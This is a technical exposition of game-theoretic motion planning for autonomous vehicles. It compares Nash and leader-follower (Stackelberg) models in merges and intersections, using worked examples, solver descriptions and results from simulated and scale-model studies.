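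In a real planner, each player's turn is a full trajectory optimisation, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that the conditions for convergence are not well understood. The process can fail to converge even in the four-cell merge if both players revise at the same time. From merge/hold, the vehicle switches to waiting and the driver to yielding, then both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever.

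### Solving both sets of conditions at once

Sadigh's planner used the condition that no small change in the driver's plan would raise the driver's reward. A Nash equilibrium requires the same of both players:

∂R_A/∂u_A = 0 and ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0

The first condition, that the car's plan is a best response to the driver's, is the leader's condition without the effect that the car's plan has by changing the driver's reply. A pipeline planner also meets this condition, but it does not meet the second, that the driver's plan is a best response to the car's.

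In the continuous merge, the conditions are 4a − 2b = 2 and 4b − 2a = 0, and solving them together gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3 without any rounds. For cars that steer and accelerate, the equations are not linear. Newton's method replaces them with linear equations that are accurate near the current guess, solves those, takes the solution as the next guess, and repeats.

ALGAMES, a solver built by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, computes Nash solutions. They preferred these to Stackelberg solutions partly because they found open-loop leaders too aggressive. The solver starts from a guess in which every car coasts without steering or braking. It takes Newton steps until the plans satisfy the dynamics and every player's optimality conditions, with a penalty for cars that come too close. Then it raises the multiplier on each constraint the plans still violate, increases the penalty tenfold and repeats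 the Newton steps.

Suppose the vehicle pushes in by a and the driver gives way by b, with rewards −(a − 1)² and −b², and the cars collide if a is greater than b. If the driver gives way by 0.2, the vehicle's best response is to push in by 0.2, and if the vehicle pushes in by 0.2, the driver's best response is to give way by 0.2. The same holds for any number between 0 and 1, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. ALGAMES uses the same multiplier λ for all players on a shared constraint. The vehicle then chooses a = 1 − λ/2 and the driver b = λ/2, and the two are equal only at λ = 1, where each goes halfway. This common multiplier helps to explain why the simulated cars share responsibility for avoiding collisions, as Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe them, but a human driver need not accept half.

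The result is a pair of open-loop plans. This pair is at best a local equilibrium, because the conditions only rule out gains from small changes. The Newton steps are guaranteed to converge only from a good enough initial guess. In 1,000 three-car merges with slightly varied starting positions, the solver failed 5 times, typically because the initial guess had the rear car driving straight through the one in front.

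### A rule for every deviation

iLQGames, the method that Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) present in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, produces feedback strategies instead. It relies on one kind of game with a known exact solution, the linear-quadratic game, in which the state changes linearly and every cost is quadratic. Driving is not like that, but it is approximately like that close to any given path. Each round has four steps.

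1. Simulate the cars under the current strategies.
2. Along the resulting path, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each player's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly, working backwards from the end of the horizon.
4. Move the strategies a small part of the way towards the solution, and start again.

A player's new strategy has the form

u(t) = û(t) − P(t) δx(t) − η α(t)

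where û(t) is the control from the previous round, δx(t) is how far the cars are from the simulated path, α(t) is the correction that the simpler game recommends, and η is the size of the step. The matrix P(t) makes this a feedback strategy, because it fixes how the player reacts if, say, the other car is two metres further forward than expected. The vehicle's strategy also takes account of the driver's P(t), so it can include moves such as edging over to make the driver brake.

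With a full step (η = 1), the new path often lies so far from the old one that the approximations no longer hold and the calculation diverges. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a value such as 0.01 usually works, though they have not proved that it always does. They also note that the final strategies are an equilibrium of the approximate game but may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation leaves out some of the interaction between the players.

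iLQGames discourages collisions only through a penalty, which someone has to tune. In intersection tests with two and four players, Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that it met their safety criterion only after they made the penalty ten times heavier, which slowed it down. They developed a rival method, ALGAMES, but the trade-off between safety and solving speed applies to penalties in general.

### One function for both players

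In some games, a single function does the work of both rewards. A game is a potential game if there is a function F such that, whenever one player changes its plan and the other does not, F changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. The continuous merge is one, with

F(a, b) = −(a − 1)² − b² − (a − b)²

F equals R_A − b² and also equals R_H − (a − 1)². The vehicle changes only a and the driver changes only b, so when either player changes its plan alone, F changes by the same amount as that player's R. At the maximum of F, neither player can do better by changing its plan alone, so the maximum is a Nash equilibrium. Setting both derivatives of F to zero gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3 again.

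F differs from the sum of the two rewards, which counts (a − b)² twice. Maximising the sum gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, with a total reward of −0.40 compared with −0.44 at the equilibrium, but the vehicle could then increase its own reward by pushing in further.

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, describe how to construct driving games of this kind. They work with costs, so their planner minimises the potential. Each player's cost may include any terms that depend only on its own plan, such as speed and comfort, plus a term for each other car, such as a collision penalty, that is the same for both cars in the pair. They argue that most published cost functions already fit this pattern or would fit it with slight changes.

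If each car also picks from a finite list of plans, a pure equilibrium always exists, and the cars always reach one by taking turns switching to a better plan. Each switch lowers the potential, so no pair of plans can recur. Because there are finitely many pairs, the switching must stop at a pair where neither car can improve by changing its own plan.

Some traffic interactions don't meet the condition on the shared terms. A driver reacts much more strongly to the car in front than to the one behind, and a courtesy term that penalises the vehicle for making the driver brake appears only in the vehicle's cost. *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2023) acknowledges that some interactions are asymmetric and proposes a way to extend the approach to them.

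### Speed and guarantees

| Method | Kind of solution | What the solution is | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | Usually open-loop | An equilibrium, if the rounds settle and each search finds the true best response | 2 updates a second in a two-player racing planner |
| ALGAMES | Open-loop | A local equilibrium at best | Merge with 2 cars: 38 ms; 3 cars: 89 ms; 4 cars: 860 ms |
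| iLQGames | Feedback | An equilibrium of an approximate game | Two cars and a pedestrian: under 250 ms |
| Potential game with a short list of actions | Open-loop | A true equilibrium among the listed actions | Two model cars: at most 0.21 ms |

The times come from different computers and problems. On the same two-car merge, iLQGames took 104 milliseconds and ALGAMES took 38, but iLQGames was faster with four cars. The last row comes from *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, where each one-tenth-scale car only had to choose one acceleration to hold for the next 1.5 seconds. There are so few options that the controller can try every pair of accelerations.

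Replanning is quicker than planning from scratch because the last plan is a good first guess for the next. iLQGames replanned in under 50 milliseconds on a small robot crossing a room with two people in it. ALGAMES updated its plan for a three-car merge 69 times a second on average, but update times varied widely, with a mean of 14 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 72. Liu and Liu take only two or three Newton steps at each instant, without finishing the calculation, and let the errors even out over time. This works well while the cars are far apart, but the errors grow when the cars meet in the middle of the intersection and the game changes quickly.

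Frequent replanning also compensates for some mistakes about the other player. In one ALGAMES simulation, a car overestimated the walking speed of a pedestrian who ignored it. The car never corrected its estimate, but as it replanned, it slowed down and steered around her.

### How much a driver cares about the other car

All these methods need the driver's reward, and drivers differ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent one of the differences with a single number, the driver's Social Value Orientation. Psychologists use this measure for how people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. It is an angle φ, and the driver maximises

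cos(φ) R_H + sin(φ) R_A

In the continuous merge, with a vehicle that cares only about its own reward, the angle changes the equilibrium as follows.

| Orientation | φ | Driver's best response | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0 |
| Egoistic | 0° | b = a/2 | a = 0.67, b = 0.33 |
| Prosocial | 45° | b = 2a/3 | a = 0.75, b = 0.5 |
| Altruistic | 90° | b = a | a = 1, b = 1 |

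Drivers with different angles behave differently, so a driver's behaviour is evidence about their angle. Schwarting and colleagues' planner predicts the driver's path for several candidate angles, compares the predictions with what the driver does, and gives more weight to the angles that fit. It then uses the estimated angle and both players' optimality conditions to solve the Nash game.

The abstract reports that this reduces errors in predicting human trajectories by 25 per cent. The figure refers to the mean squared error in predicted position over 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline is a planner that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. With the baseline's error set at 1, the errors were:

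| Prediction model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Nash game, egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Nash game, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Nash game, angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The game alone accounts for about 5 of the 25 percentage points, and the social orientation accounts for the rest. Because the 25 per cent reduction is in squared error, the typical error in metres falls by about 13 per cent. These figures do not measure how well a vehicle drives with the method. Schwarting and colleagues illustrated that only in simulated merges and left turns.

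It is also unclear whether the angle captures a driver's character. In the paper's detailed example of a merge, the driver in the main lane looks egoistic at first, becomes more prosocial about three seconds later while opening a gap, and returns to egoistic once the other car is in. A parameter that can change this quickly may compensate for other errors in the model, such as not accounting for a driver who slows down for traffic ahead. It would still be useful for prediction. Across drivers, however, the estimates are more competitive for merging drivers than for the drivers they merge in front of.

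### When the two cars settle on different equilibria

Merge/yield and wait/hold are both equilibria of the four-cell merge, but the vehicle and the driver may plan for different ones. If the vehicle plans for merge/yield and the driver for wait/hold, the vehicle merges while the driver holds, and they crash. In the opposite case, the vehicle waits and the driver yields, so neither goes first. The Nash conditions don't prevent either mismatch, because they apply to a pair of plans and each player chooses only one.

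Trajectory games have the same problem. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway and ran iLQGames from 500 random starting guesses. Nearly all the solutions fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. The starting guess determines which equilibrium the solver finds, but it contains no information about what the other people intend.

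A potential function does not determine which equilibrium the cars choose in the four-cell merge either, because it has the same value, 3, at both. When *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* put two identical Nash controllers at equal distances from an intersection, both cars yielded and stayed stopped. When several pairs are equally good, the controller keeps the first one its search finds, so each car may have picked the equilibrium in which it waits. A small difference in starting position was enough to make one car go first.

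Zhang and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the lowest total cost to all the cars. This is reasonable when one equilibrium is clearly better overall, for instance if waiting would force the vehicle to stop while yielding would delay the driver by a second. In the four-cell merge, both equilibria have a total cost of 4, so the rule can't choose between them. It also doesn't prevent a crash if the driver has a different equilibrium in mind.

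A more promising remedy is to infer from the driver's behavior which equilibrium they are following. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) start iLQGames from many initial guesses to collect a set of possible equilibria. Each equilibrium predicts where everyone will be a moment later. The robot raises the probability of the equilibria whose predictions match what happens, then follows its own strategy from the most likely one.

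Suppose the vehicle assigns equal probability to merge/yield and wait/hold. Under merge/yield the driver should slow by 1 metre per second over the next step, and under wait/hold the driver should not slow at all. Drivers typically deviate from either prediction by about 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle then observes the driver slow by 0.8 metres per second. This is 3.3 times as likely under merge/yield as under wait/hold, so the probability of merge/yield rises from 50 to 77 per cent. A second such observation would raise it to 92 per cent.

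In simulations of a robot moving among people, Peters and colleagues found that this method improved the robot's predictions and lowered the costs of all the players, including the simulated humans. The method assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium, and it leaves the choice to them. In a merge with one driver, the vehicle would therefore wait for signs of what the driver intends. If the driver is also waiting for signs from the vehicle, the driver will give none until one of them moves.

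## The two models compared on the same traffic scenes

In the continuous merge, the vehicle pushes in by a and the driver gives way by b. The earlier sections contain the solutions for when both players choose at once and when the vehicle leads. When the driver leads, the same calculation gives a third outcome.

| Who commits first | a | b | Vehicle's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
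| Nobody (Nash) | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Vehicle | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Driver | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The vehicle gains about 0.02 by leading instead of choosing at the same time as the driver, while the driver loses about 0.10. The total reward falls from −0.44 to −0.52. The vehicle gains so little because it has to push in further than it would otherwise like, and this makes the driver give way by only another 0.07. The vehicle would lose much more by following than it gains by leading. It gets 0.12 less as follower than as leader, so a designer who expects one side to lead has a strong reason to want the vehicle to do so.

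### Why the model favours the leader

The vehicle's gain from leading is not peculiar to this example. Take any pure Nash equilibrium (û_A, û_H), and suppose that the driver has exactly one best response to each of the vehicle's plans. In the equilibrium, û_H is a best response to û_A, so it must be BR_H(û_A). A leading vehicle could therefore commit to û_A, the driver would reply with û_H, and the vehicle would get its equilibrium reward. Since the leader chooses the best of all its plans, and û_A is one of them,

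max over u_A of R_A(x(0), u_A, BR_H(u_A)) ≥ R_A(x(0), û_A, û_H)

The leader does at least as well as it would in any pure equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. In the four-cell merge, the two pure equilibria give the vehicle payoffs of 3 and 1, and it gets 3 by leading.

The argument can fail if the driver has several best responses. In the earlier table where the driver is indifferent after a merge, merge/yield is a Nash equilibrium that gives the vehicle 3, but a pessimistic leader waits and gets only 1.

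The proof also assumes that the vehicle's estimate of the driver's reward is correct. In the earlier example where the driver's penalty for giving way is three times the vehicle's estimate, the leader gets −0.40. A simultaneous-move planner that computes the Nash solution from the same wrong estimate pushes in by 0.67 and does better, getting −0.36.

The two models give the same solution when the leader has nothing to gain by influencing the driver. At a Nash equilibrium, a small change in the vehicle's plan has no direct effect on its reward. The leader also counts the effect through the driver's reply, (∂R_A/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_A), so it stays at the equilibrium only if this product is also zero. In the continuous merge, the product is 2(2/3 − 1/3) × 1/2 = 1/3, so the leader pushes in further. But if the driver can give way by at most 0.3, small changes in the vehicle's plan no longer affect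 the reply, and both models give a = 0.65 and b = 0.3.

The solutions also coincide in many games with only a few actions. Zhang and colleagues let the surrounding cars either assert themselves or yield. Assuming that yielding leaves those cars worse off and the vehicle better off, they prove that any Nash equilibrium in which the other cars yield is also the solution with the vehicle as leader. Such an equilibrium already gives the vehicle its best outcome in the whole table, so it can't do better by leading.

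They then simulated 500 merges for each of several prior beliefs about the other cars, varying the vehicle's starting position by up to 10 metres and its speed by up to 5 metres per second. The Nash equilibrium they selected matched the Stackelberg solution for one leader or the other. The surrounding cars yielded most often when the vehicle led and least often when they led, with the Nash solution in between. In a game like this, choosing a Nash equilibrium amounts to choosing who goes first. When the players can push in or give way by degrees, the Nash solution can instead be a compromise, as in the continuous merge.

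### When the leader leaves all the braking to the driver

Le Cleac'h and colleagues have a more basic objection to leader-follower planning with open-loop plans. If each player's reward depends only on its own path and a constraint forbids collisions, the leader can plan as though the road were empty, because the follower has to avoid it. They conclude that the leader has the right of way in any situation. In their illustration, a slow car leads and cuts in front of a fast one. This overly aggressive behaviour led them to prefer Nash solutions.

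The constrained example from the previous section, with rewards −(a − 1)² and −b² and a collision if a is greater than b, shows how this happens. If the vehicle leads, it chooses a = 1, and the driver has to give way completely. The vehicle gets 0 and the driver −1, whereas in the ALGAMES solution each goes halfway and gets −0.25. The collision constraint applies to the vehicle too, but it only rules out actions that leave the driver no way to avoid a crash. If the driver could give way by at most 0.3, the vehicle would push in by 0.3 and leave no margin.

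Penalising the leader for coming too close is a limited remedy, because the penalty restrains the vehicle less the more reliably the driver avoids it. The original continuous merge has such a penalty, and the leader still pushes in by 0.8. If the driver minds closeness nine times as much and the vehicle's reward stays the same, the driver gives way by 0.9a and the leader pushes in by 0.99.

Penalising the vehicle for the effort it demands of the driver works better. If the designer adds −b² to the vehicle's reward in the continuous merge, the leader chooses a = 2/3 and the driver b = 1/3, which is the original Nash solution. In the constrained example, the same term makes each player go halfway. Burger and colleagues' limit on the driver's braking serves a similar purpose. A leader can therefore take the driver's effort into account, but only if the designer has a reasonable estimate of how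 much the driver minds giving way.

The designer can also change which car is responsible for avoiding a collision. Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, make the car behind responsible, whether it is the leader or the follower, and make both cars responsible when they are side by side. A leader approaching from behind then has to keep its own distance, while a leader in front can still rely on the follower to avoid a collision.

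Feedback strategies weaken the objection in a different way, because the leader no longer commits to a whole path. Suppose the leader is an autonomous vehicle that intends to change lanes in three seconds. In an open-loop game, the driver has to be out of the way by then, but in a feedback game the vehicle decides at that moment, based on where the cars are. If the driver has held speed and is alongside, they can't get clear in one time step, so the vehicle has to stay in its lane. A driver who foresees this has a reason to hold speed, and the vehicle has to account for that from the start.

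Le Cleac'h and colleagues accept this exception. They write that a Stackelberg strategy based on the current state "seems to capture" the interaction, but that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Replanning an open-loop solution has part of the same effect. The vehicle won't move over while the driver is alongside, but each new plan again assumes that the driver will make room later.

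### Comparisons in simulated traffic

Of five studies from 2020 to 2026 that ran both the leader-follower and simultaneous-move models on the same traffic scenes, four simulated all the cars and one used one-tenth-scale cars. None had a human driving the other car, so they show how the planners perform against other computer programs, which may not behave like human drivers.

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated two lane changes. In the first, the vehicle's lane is about to end. The vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, 2 metres ahead of a car in the next lane that is travelling at 15. In the second, the vehicle comes up behind a slow car on a three-lane highway and can stay behind it or overtake on either side. The vehicle's cost combines safety, comfort and travel efficiency, with different weights for aggressive, normal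 and conservative driving. In the Stackelberg version, the vehicle always leads. These are the vehicle's costs with the normal driving style:

| Test | Part of the cost | Nash | Vehicle leads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Safety | 153 | 119 | 22% |
| | Comfort | 183 | 147 | 20% |
| | Travel efficiency | 275 | 215 | 22% |
| Overtaking | Safety | 152 | 105 | 31% |
| | Comfort | 191 | 142 | 26% |
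| | Travel efficiency | 279 | 205 | 27% |

The two tests use different units, so only the percentages are comparable between them. The paper's text gives 34 per cent for comfort in overtaking, but its figures give 26. In the merge, the leading vehicle started its lane change after 5.4 seconds instead of 5.0, with a gap of 18.9 metres instead of 18.1, so it did not get these results by cutting in early. With the aggressive style, it waited half a second longer than in the Nash version, and its safety cost was 45 per cent lower.

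Hang and colleagues conclude that the Stackelberg approach performs better. But they report only the leader's costs, and the proof above gives a reason to expect a leader's total cost to be lower than in the simultaneous-move game. In the continuous merge, leading cuts the vehicle's cost by 10 per cent and raises the driver's by 44 per cent. Without the follower's costs, we can't tell whether the follower was also worse off in Hang and colleagues' scenes.

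*Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, a later study, is more informative because its safety measure covers pairs of cars. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran their planner on a real-time control computer connected to simulated cars, all of them autonomous. In each Stackelberg game, the leader was the car that would reach the conflict point first. For crossing paths, the safety measure is the difference between the two cars' arrival times at that point. In one test with five cars, the smallest difference for a crossing pair was 2.5 seconds in the Nash solution and 3.9 in the Stackelberg solution. For a pair merging into the same lane, it was 2.4 seconds in the Nash solution and 2.5 in the Stackelberg solution.

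The cars' overall behaviour was similar under both models, and their aggressiveness made a larger difference than the choice of model. In the three-car Stackelberg tests, two cars turning left were at least 3.8 seconds apart when both had an aggressiveness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When their aggressiveness was 0.8 and 0.9, the smallest gap was 0.8 seconds. Setting aggressiveness badly can therefore reduce safety more than the choice of model is likely to improve it.

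In both of these studies, the other cars follow the same game model that the autonomous vehicle uses to predict them. Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Their surrounding cars followed a fixed rule, extrapolating the vehicle's motion at constant velocity and reacting only when it came within a certain sideways distance. The vehicle had 100 metres to merge, and each planner made 200 attempts at each traffic speed.

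| Traffic speed | Measure | Nash | Vehicle leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 m/s | Collisions | 1% | 6% |
| | Time to merge | 8.75 s | 8.17 s |
| About 10 m/s | Collisions | 5% | 11% |
| | Time to merge | 6.92 s | 6.90 s |

Here the leader-follower planner had more collisions than the Nash planner. It saved about half a second in slow traffic and almost nothing in fast traffic. A third planner, which chose the lowest-cost path, collided in 30 per cent of the faster runs, more than either game-based planner. Zhang and colleagues were proposing the Nash planner, so the comparison calls for some caution. Still, the result fits the earlier concern about followers that only extrapolate the vehicle's motion.

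Cinar and Laine ran the largest comparison, a two-car race with 2,000 random starts for each of 16 pairings of planners. Each car could plan as a leader, as a follower, or for a Nash equilibrium, or it could assume its opponent would keep a constant velocity. A run lasted at most 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each and ended early if a car left the road or the cars collided. Runs averaged 39.8 steps with two Nash planners, 34.5 with a leader and a follower, whose roles are consistent, and 21.0 with two leaders.

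Averaged over all four kinds of opponent, planning as leader gave the lowest cost but the shortest runs, at 28.9 steps. Nash planners lasted 38.3 steps, followers 42.1 and constant-velocity planners 39.4, so the Nash model was no safer than a simple forecast. But the cars in this game get a reward for being faster than their opponent, which is not most people's goal when they merge, so the experiment is better evidence about leaders in a contest than about leaders in ordinary traffic.

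With more than two cars, a planner can solve one game for all of them or a separate game for each pair. The master's thesis *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games* compares these options for both models at simulated intersections. According to Kataria, Yan and Liu's summary, a related study by Bateman and colleagues found that Nash games with all the cars may work better than pairwise games when someone breaks the traffic rules. However, games with all the cars take longer to solve as the number of cars grows.

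### Two model cars at an intersection

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu had two one-tenth-scale cars approach an intersection on straight, crossing paths. Each car's cost function included acceleration, closeness to the other car, and deviations from its desired speed. In most tests, both cars started from rest, 1 metre from the centre. In the tests with unequal starts, the car under test was 1.2 metres away and the other car 1 metre. The researchers also gave the cars conflicting roles, and had the other car ignore the game by holding its speed or braking unexpectedly.

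| Test on the model cars | Outcome | Mean computing time | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal start | Both yield and stay stopped | 0.04 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Nash, unequal start | One car goes first | 0.05 ms | 0.13 ms |
| Leader and follower, equal start | Leader goes, follower yields | 0.28 ms | 0.76 ms |
| Leader and follower, unequal start | Depends on roles and positions | 0.29 ms | 0.52 ms |
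| Two leaders | Collision | 0.28 ms | 0.70 ms |
| Two followers | Both yield | 0.28 ms | 0.70 ms |
| Other car holds speed; Nash | Car under test yields | 0.04 ms | 0.21 ms |
| Other car holds speed; leader | Car under test yields | 0.28 ms | 0.58 ms |
| Other car brakes; Nash | Car under test stays stopped | 0.04 ms | 0.09 ms |
| Other car brakes; follower | Car under test stays stopped | 0.28 ms | 0.71 ms |
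| Other car brakes; leader | Car under test goes | 0.27 ms | 0.65 ms |

The models differ most clearly in the equal start. Consistent leader and follower roles determine which car goes first, while the Nash controllers end in the deadlock described in the previous section. In the matching simulation, the leader averaged 0.375 metres per second, compared with 0.151 for the Nash car before and after it stopped. But the unequal start removed the deadlock, and two cars seldom reach an intersection at exactly the same moment.

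The leader in these tests is more careful than the one Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe. Its cost function penalizes closeness to the other car, and it yields when no response by the follower would make crossing safe enough. It also yielded to a car that held its speed regardless of what the leader did, but it left less room than the Nash controller. When Kataria and colleagues simulated this test, the leader's centre came within 1.26 metres of the other car's, compared with 2.29 metres for the Nash car. The leader was also faster, averaging 0.20 metres per second compared with 0.13.

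When both cars acted as leader, they collided in the hardware test. Kataria and colleagues report that one car yielded in simulation, and they attribute the difference to errors in the real cars' estimates of position and speed. But they also report that the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. A one-tenth-scale car is about 40 centimetres long, so two solid cars would have collided in that run too. The conflict in roles therefore seems enough to cause the crash without these errors.

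Computing time is not a reason to prefer either model in a game this small. The Stackelberg controller took about seven times as long as the Nash controller on average, but its slowest calculation took 0.76 milliseconds, far below the 10 milliseconds available per control step. The difference was also small in Hang and colleagues' simulated intersections, where the larger game took 11.6 milliseconds per step with Nash and 12.9 milliseconds with Stackelberg.

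The tests with unexpected braking show an advantage of leading that the average rewards don't capture. The other car approached quickly and then slowed down, which left the intersection free. The Nash car and the follower had already stopped and stayed stopped, while the leader drove on. If a human driver in the other car had braked to let the leader through, driving on would save time. If the driver had braked for some other reason and was about to speed up again, driving on could cause a crash. The controller can't distinguish the two cases.

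## Deciding who leads, and what happens when the roles conflict

In the tests with model cars, the researchers decided in advance which car would lead. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, the role is a binary input to each controller. On the road, nobody assigns the driver a role, and the leader-follower model does not determine who leads. The vehicle therefore needs a rule for deciding who leads, and that rule only works if the driver is acting on a compatible one.

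### Rules for choosing the leader

Many planners make their own vehicle the leader, as Sadigh's does. Zhang and colleagues object that most Stackelberg methods for merging do this although the reason "is not always clear", and that a vehicle on the road can switch between leading and following. In the continuous merge, the vehicle gets a higher payoff by leading than by following, but so does the driver, so the vehicle's gain is not evidence that the driver will follow. In Yoo and Langari's highway model, every driver solves a separate game as its leader, so two neighbouring drivers may each expect the other to respond.

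Other rules choose the leader based on the traffic scene, such as the first-to-arrive rule of Hang and colleagues. *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (2021) compares three ways of choosing the leader in a model of cars and pedestrians sharing the same space: at random, always the pedestrian, or always the faster road user, which means the car. Choosing the faster road user worked best.

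Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, base the roles on right of way. Their model simulates traffic where there are no signals or signs, and it applies these rules to each pair of cars in order:

1. If both cars are inside the intersection, the one nearer its exit leads.
2. Otherwise, the one nearer the entrance, or already past it, leads.
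3. If the distances are too similar for a driver to tell apart and the cars come from adjacent roads, the car on the right leads.
4. If there is still no leader, a car going straight leads a car that is turning.

When none of the rules applies, both cars act as followers. The rules never produce two leaders if both cars use the same measurements, but real cars measure separately and can both take the lead. Suppose the autonomous vehicle is on the right and the rules treat any difference in distance under 2 metres as a tie. The driver judges their own car to be 2.1 metres nearer and takes the lead under the second rule. The autonomous vehicle measures the difference as 1.9 metres and takes the lead under the third rule.

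With more than two cars, the rules can produce a cycle of leaders and followers. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each has another on its right, so none leads all the others. Li and colleagues break such deadlocks the way they observe people doing it. Once all the cars in conflict have stopped and none plans to move, each creeps forward with a certain probability. If that probability is p for each of two cars, the chance that exactly one moves is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so breaking the deadlock may take several tries. In one of their simulations, eight cars arrived at the same moment and stopped. One crept forward and so became the leader of all the others, which crossed after it in clockwise order.

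### Two leaders and two followers

The table below shows how much reward the cars lose when their roles conflict. Each car chooses its action assuming that the other has taken the opposite role. The first two rows are the solutions already worked out, and the other two combine actions from those solutions. The vehicle's reward comes first in each pair.

| Roles | Merge table | Rewards | Continuous merge | Rewards |
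|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle leads, driver follows | merge / yield | 3, 1 | a = 0.8, b = 0.4 | −0.20, −0.32 |
| Driver leads, vehicle follows | wait / hold | 1, 3 | a = 0.6, b = 0.2 | −0.32, −0.20 |
| Both lead | merge / hold | −10, −10 | a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | −0.40, −0.40 |
| Both follow | wait / yield | 0, 0 | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | −0.20, −0.20 |

When both players act as leaders, they do badly in both games. When both act as followers in the merge table, they stand still, though each would be better off even going second. In the continuous merge, two followers get −0.20 each, which is better than the −0.222 each gets in the Nash solution.

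In the merge table, only one car can go first, and if both yield, neither uses the opening. In the continuous merge, both can yield a little, and both would gain by yielding slightly more than they do at the Nash solution. Each player's reward includes its own discomfort at being too close but not the other's, so the vehicle pushes in slightly too far and the driver gives way slightly too little. A follower expects the other player to be more assertive than in the Nash solution, so it makes more room. When both act as followers, they happen to reach a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the pair of actions with the highest total reward.

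That result depends on how strongly the cars affect each other. If the closeness term counts nine times as much in both rewards and both cars follow, the driver gives way by 0.83 but the vehicle pushes in by only 0.17, so it hardly uses the gap the driver opens. Each gets −4.50, compared with −0.25 in the Nash solution and −6.28 if both lead. Two followers do better than the Nash solution only while the weight on closeness is below about 1.5. Above that, the continuous merge increasingly resembles the merge table, with each car holding back for the other.

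In the continuous merge, too, the vehicle gains from leading only if the driver is still watching and will give way less when the vehicle pushes in less. If the driver has already settled on giving way by 0.4, the vehicle gets −0.20 whether it pushes in by 0.8 or by 0.6. If the driver has settled on 0.2, the vehicle does better with 0.6. Against a driver who has already decided, the follower's action of 0.6 is therefore never worse than the leader's 0.8.

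### Treating the role as unknown

In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) have the vehicle estimate from the driver's motion whether the driver is leading or following, rather than assuming it in advance. In a forced merge, the vehicle's lane is ending, and the next lane may not have a large enough gap unless someone makes room.

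Their two roles come from Li and colleagues' intersection model and differ from the Stackelberg roles. Because people react with a delay, the follower must choose an action before seeing the leader's current one. It therefore picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome over everything the leader might do. The leader predicts this cautious plan and chooses its best response to it. In the merge table, a driver who yields gets 0 at worst and one who holds speed gets −10 at worst, so a following driver yields and a leading vehicle merges, as before. In the continuous merge, if a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, the following driver gives way by 0.5 and the leading vehicle pushes in by 0.75. The vehicle benefits from the follower's caution, so the driver doesn't need to see it commit.

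The vehicle starts with a probability of 0.5 for each role. At every step it predicts where the driver would be as a leader and as a follower, then compares both predictions with what it observes:

P(role | data up to t) = N(r_role; 0, W) · P(role | data up to t − 1) / C

Here r_role is the difference between the observed state and the one predicted for that role. N is the normal density with mean zero and covariance W, which reflects how far drivers tend to stray from the model. C is the sum of the numerator over both roles, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. Peters and colleagues used the same kind of update to find out which equilibrium people were following. Liu and colleagues assume that the role stays the same throughout the merge.

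The vehicle may face several cars at once, and it treats each as a separate two-player game. With m cars, it solves this problem:

maximise over plans γ: Σ_k Σ_role P(role of car k) · R(γ, response of car k in that role)

subject to: Σ_k P(γ is safe with respect to car k) ≥ m − ε

The first line is the expected reward, summed over the cars, and the second limits the risk. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the chances of a conflict with each car may add up to at most 10 per cent. A plan with a 4 per cent chance of conflict with each of three cars would be ruled out, because the total is 12 per cent. In the merge table, the risk limit means the vehicle needs a 90 per cent probability that the other car will yield, rather than 79 per cent, before it merges.

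The vehicle compares 162 candidate plans, which differ in when it starts to change lanes and whether it gives up partway. The predicted responses depend on the plan, because a driver in either role reacts to where the vehicle is. Even a leader may make room, slowing down for safety and comfort when they foresee that the vehicle will merge. Merging becomes increasingly likely as the lane runs out, because of the penalty for leaving the road. Computing the two roles' responses takes too long while driving, so a neural network learns them in advance.

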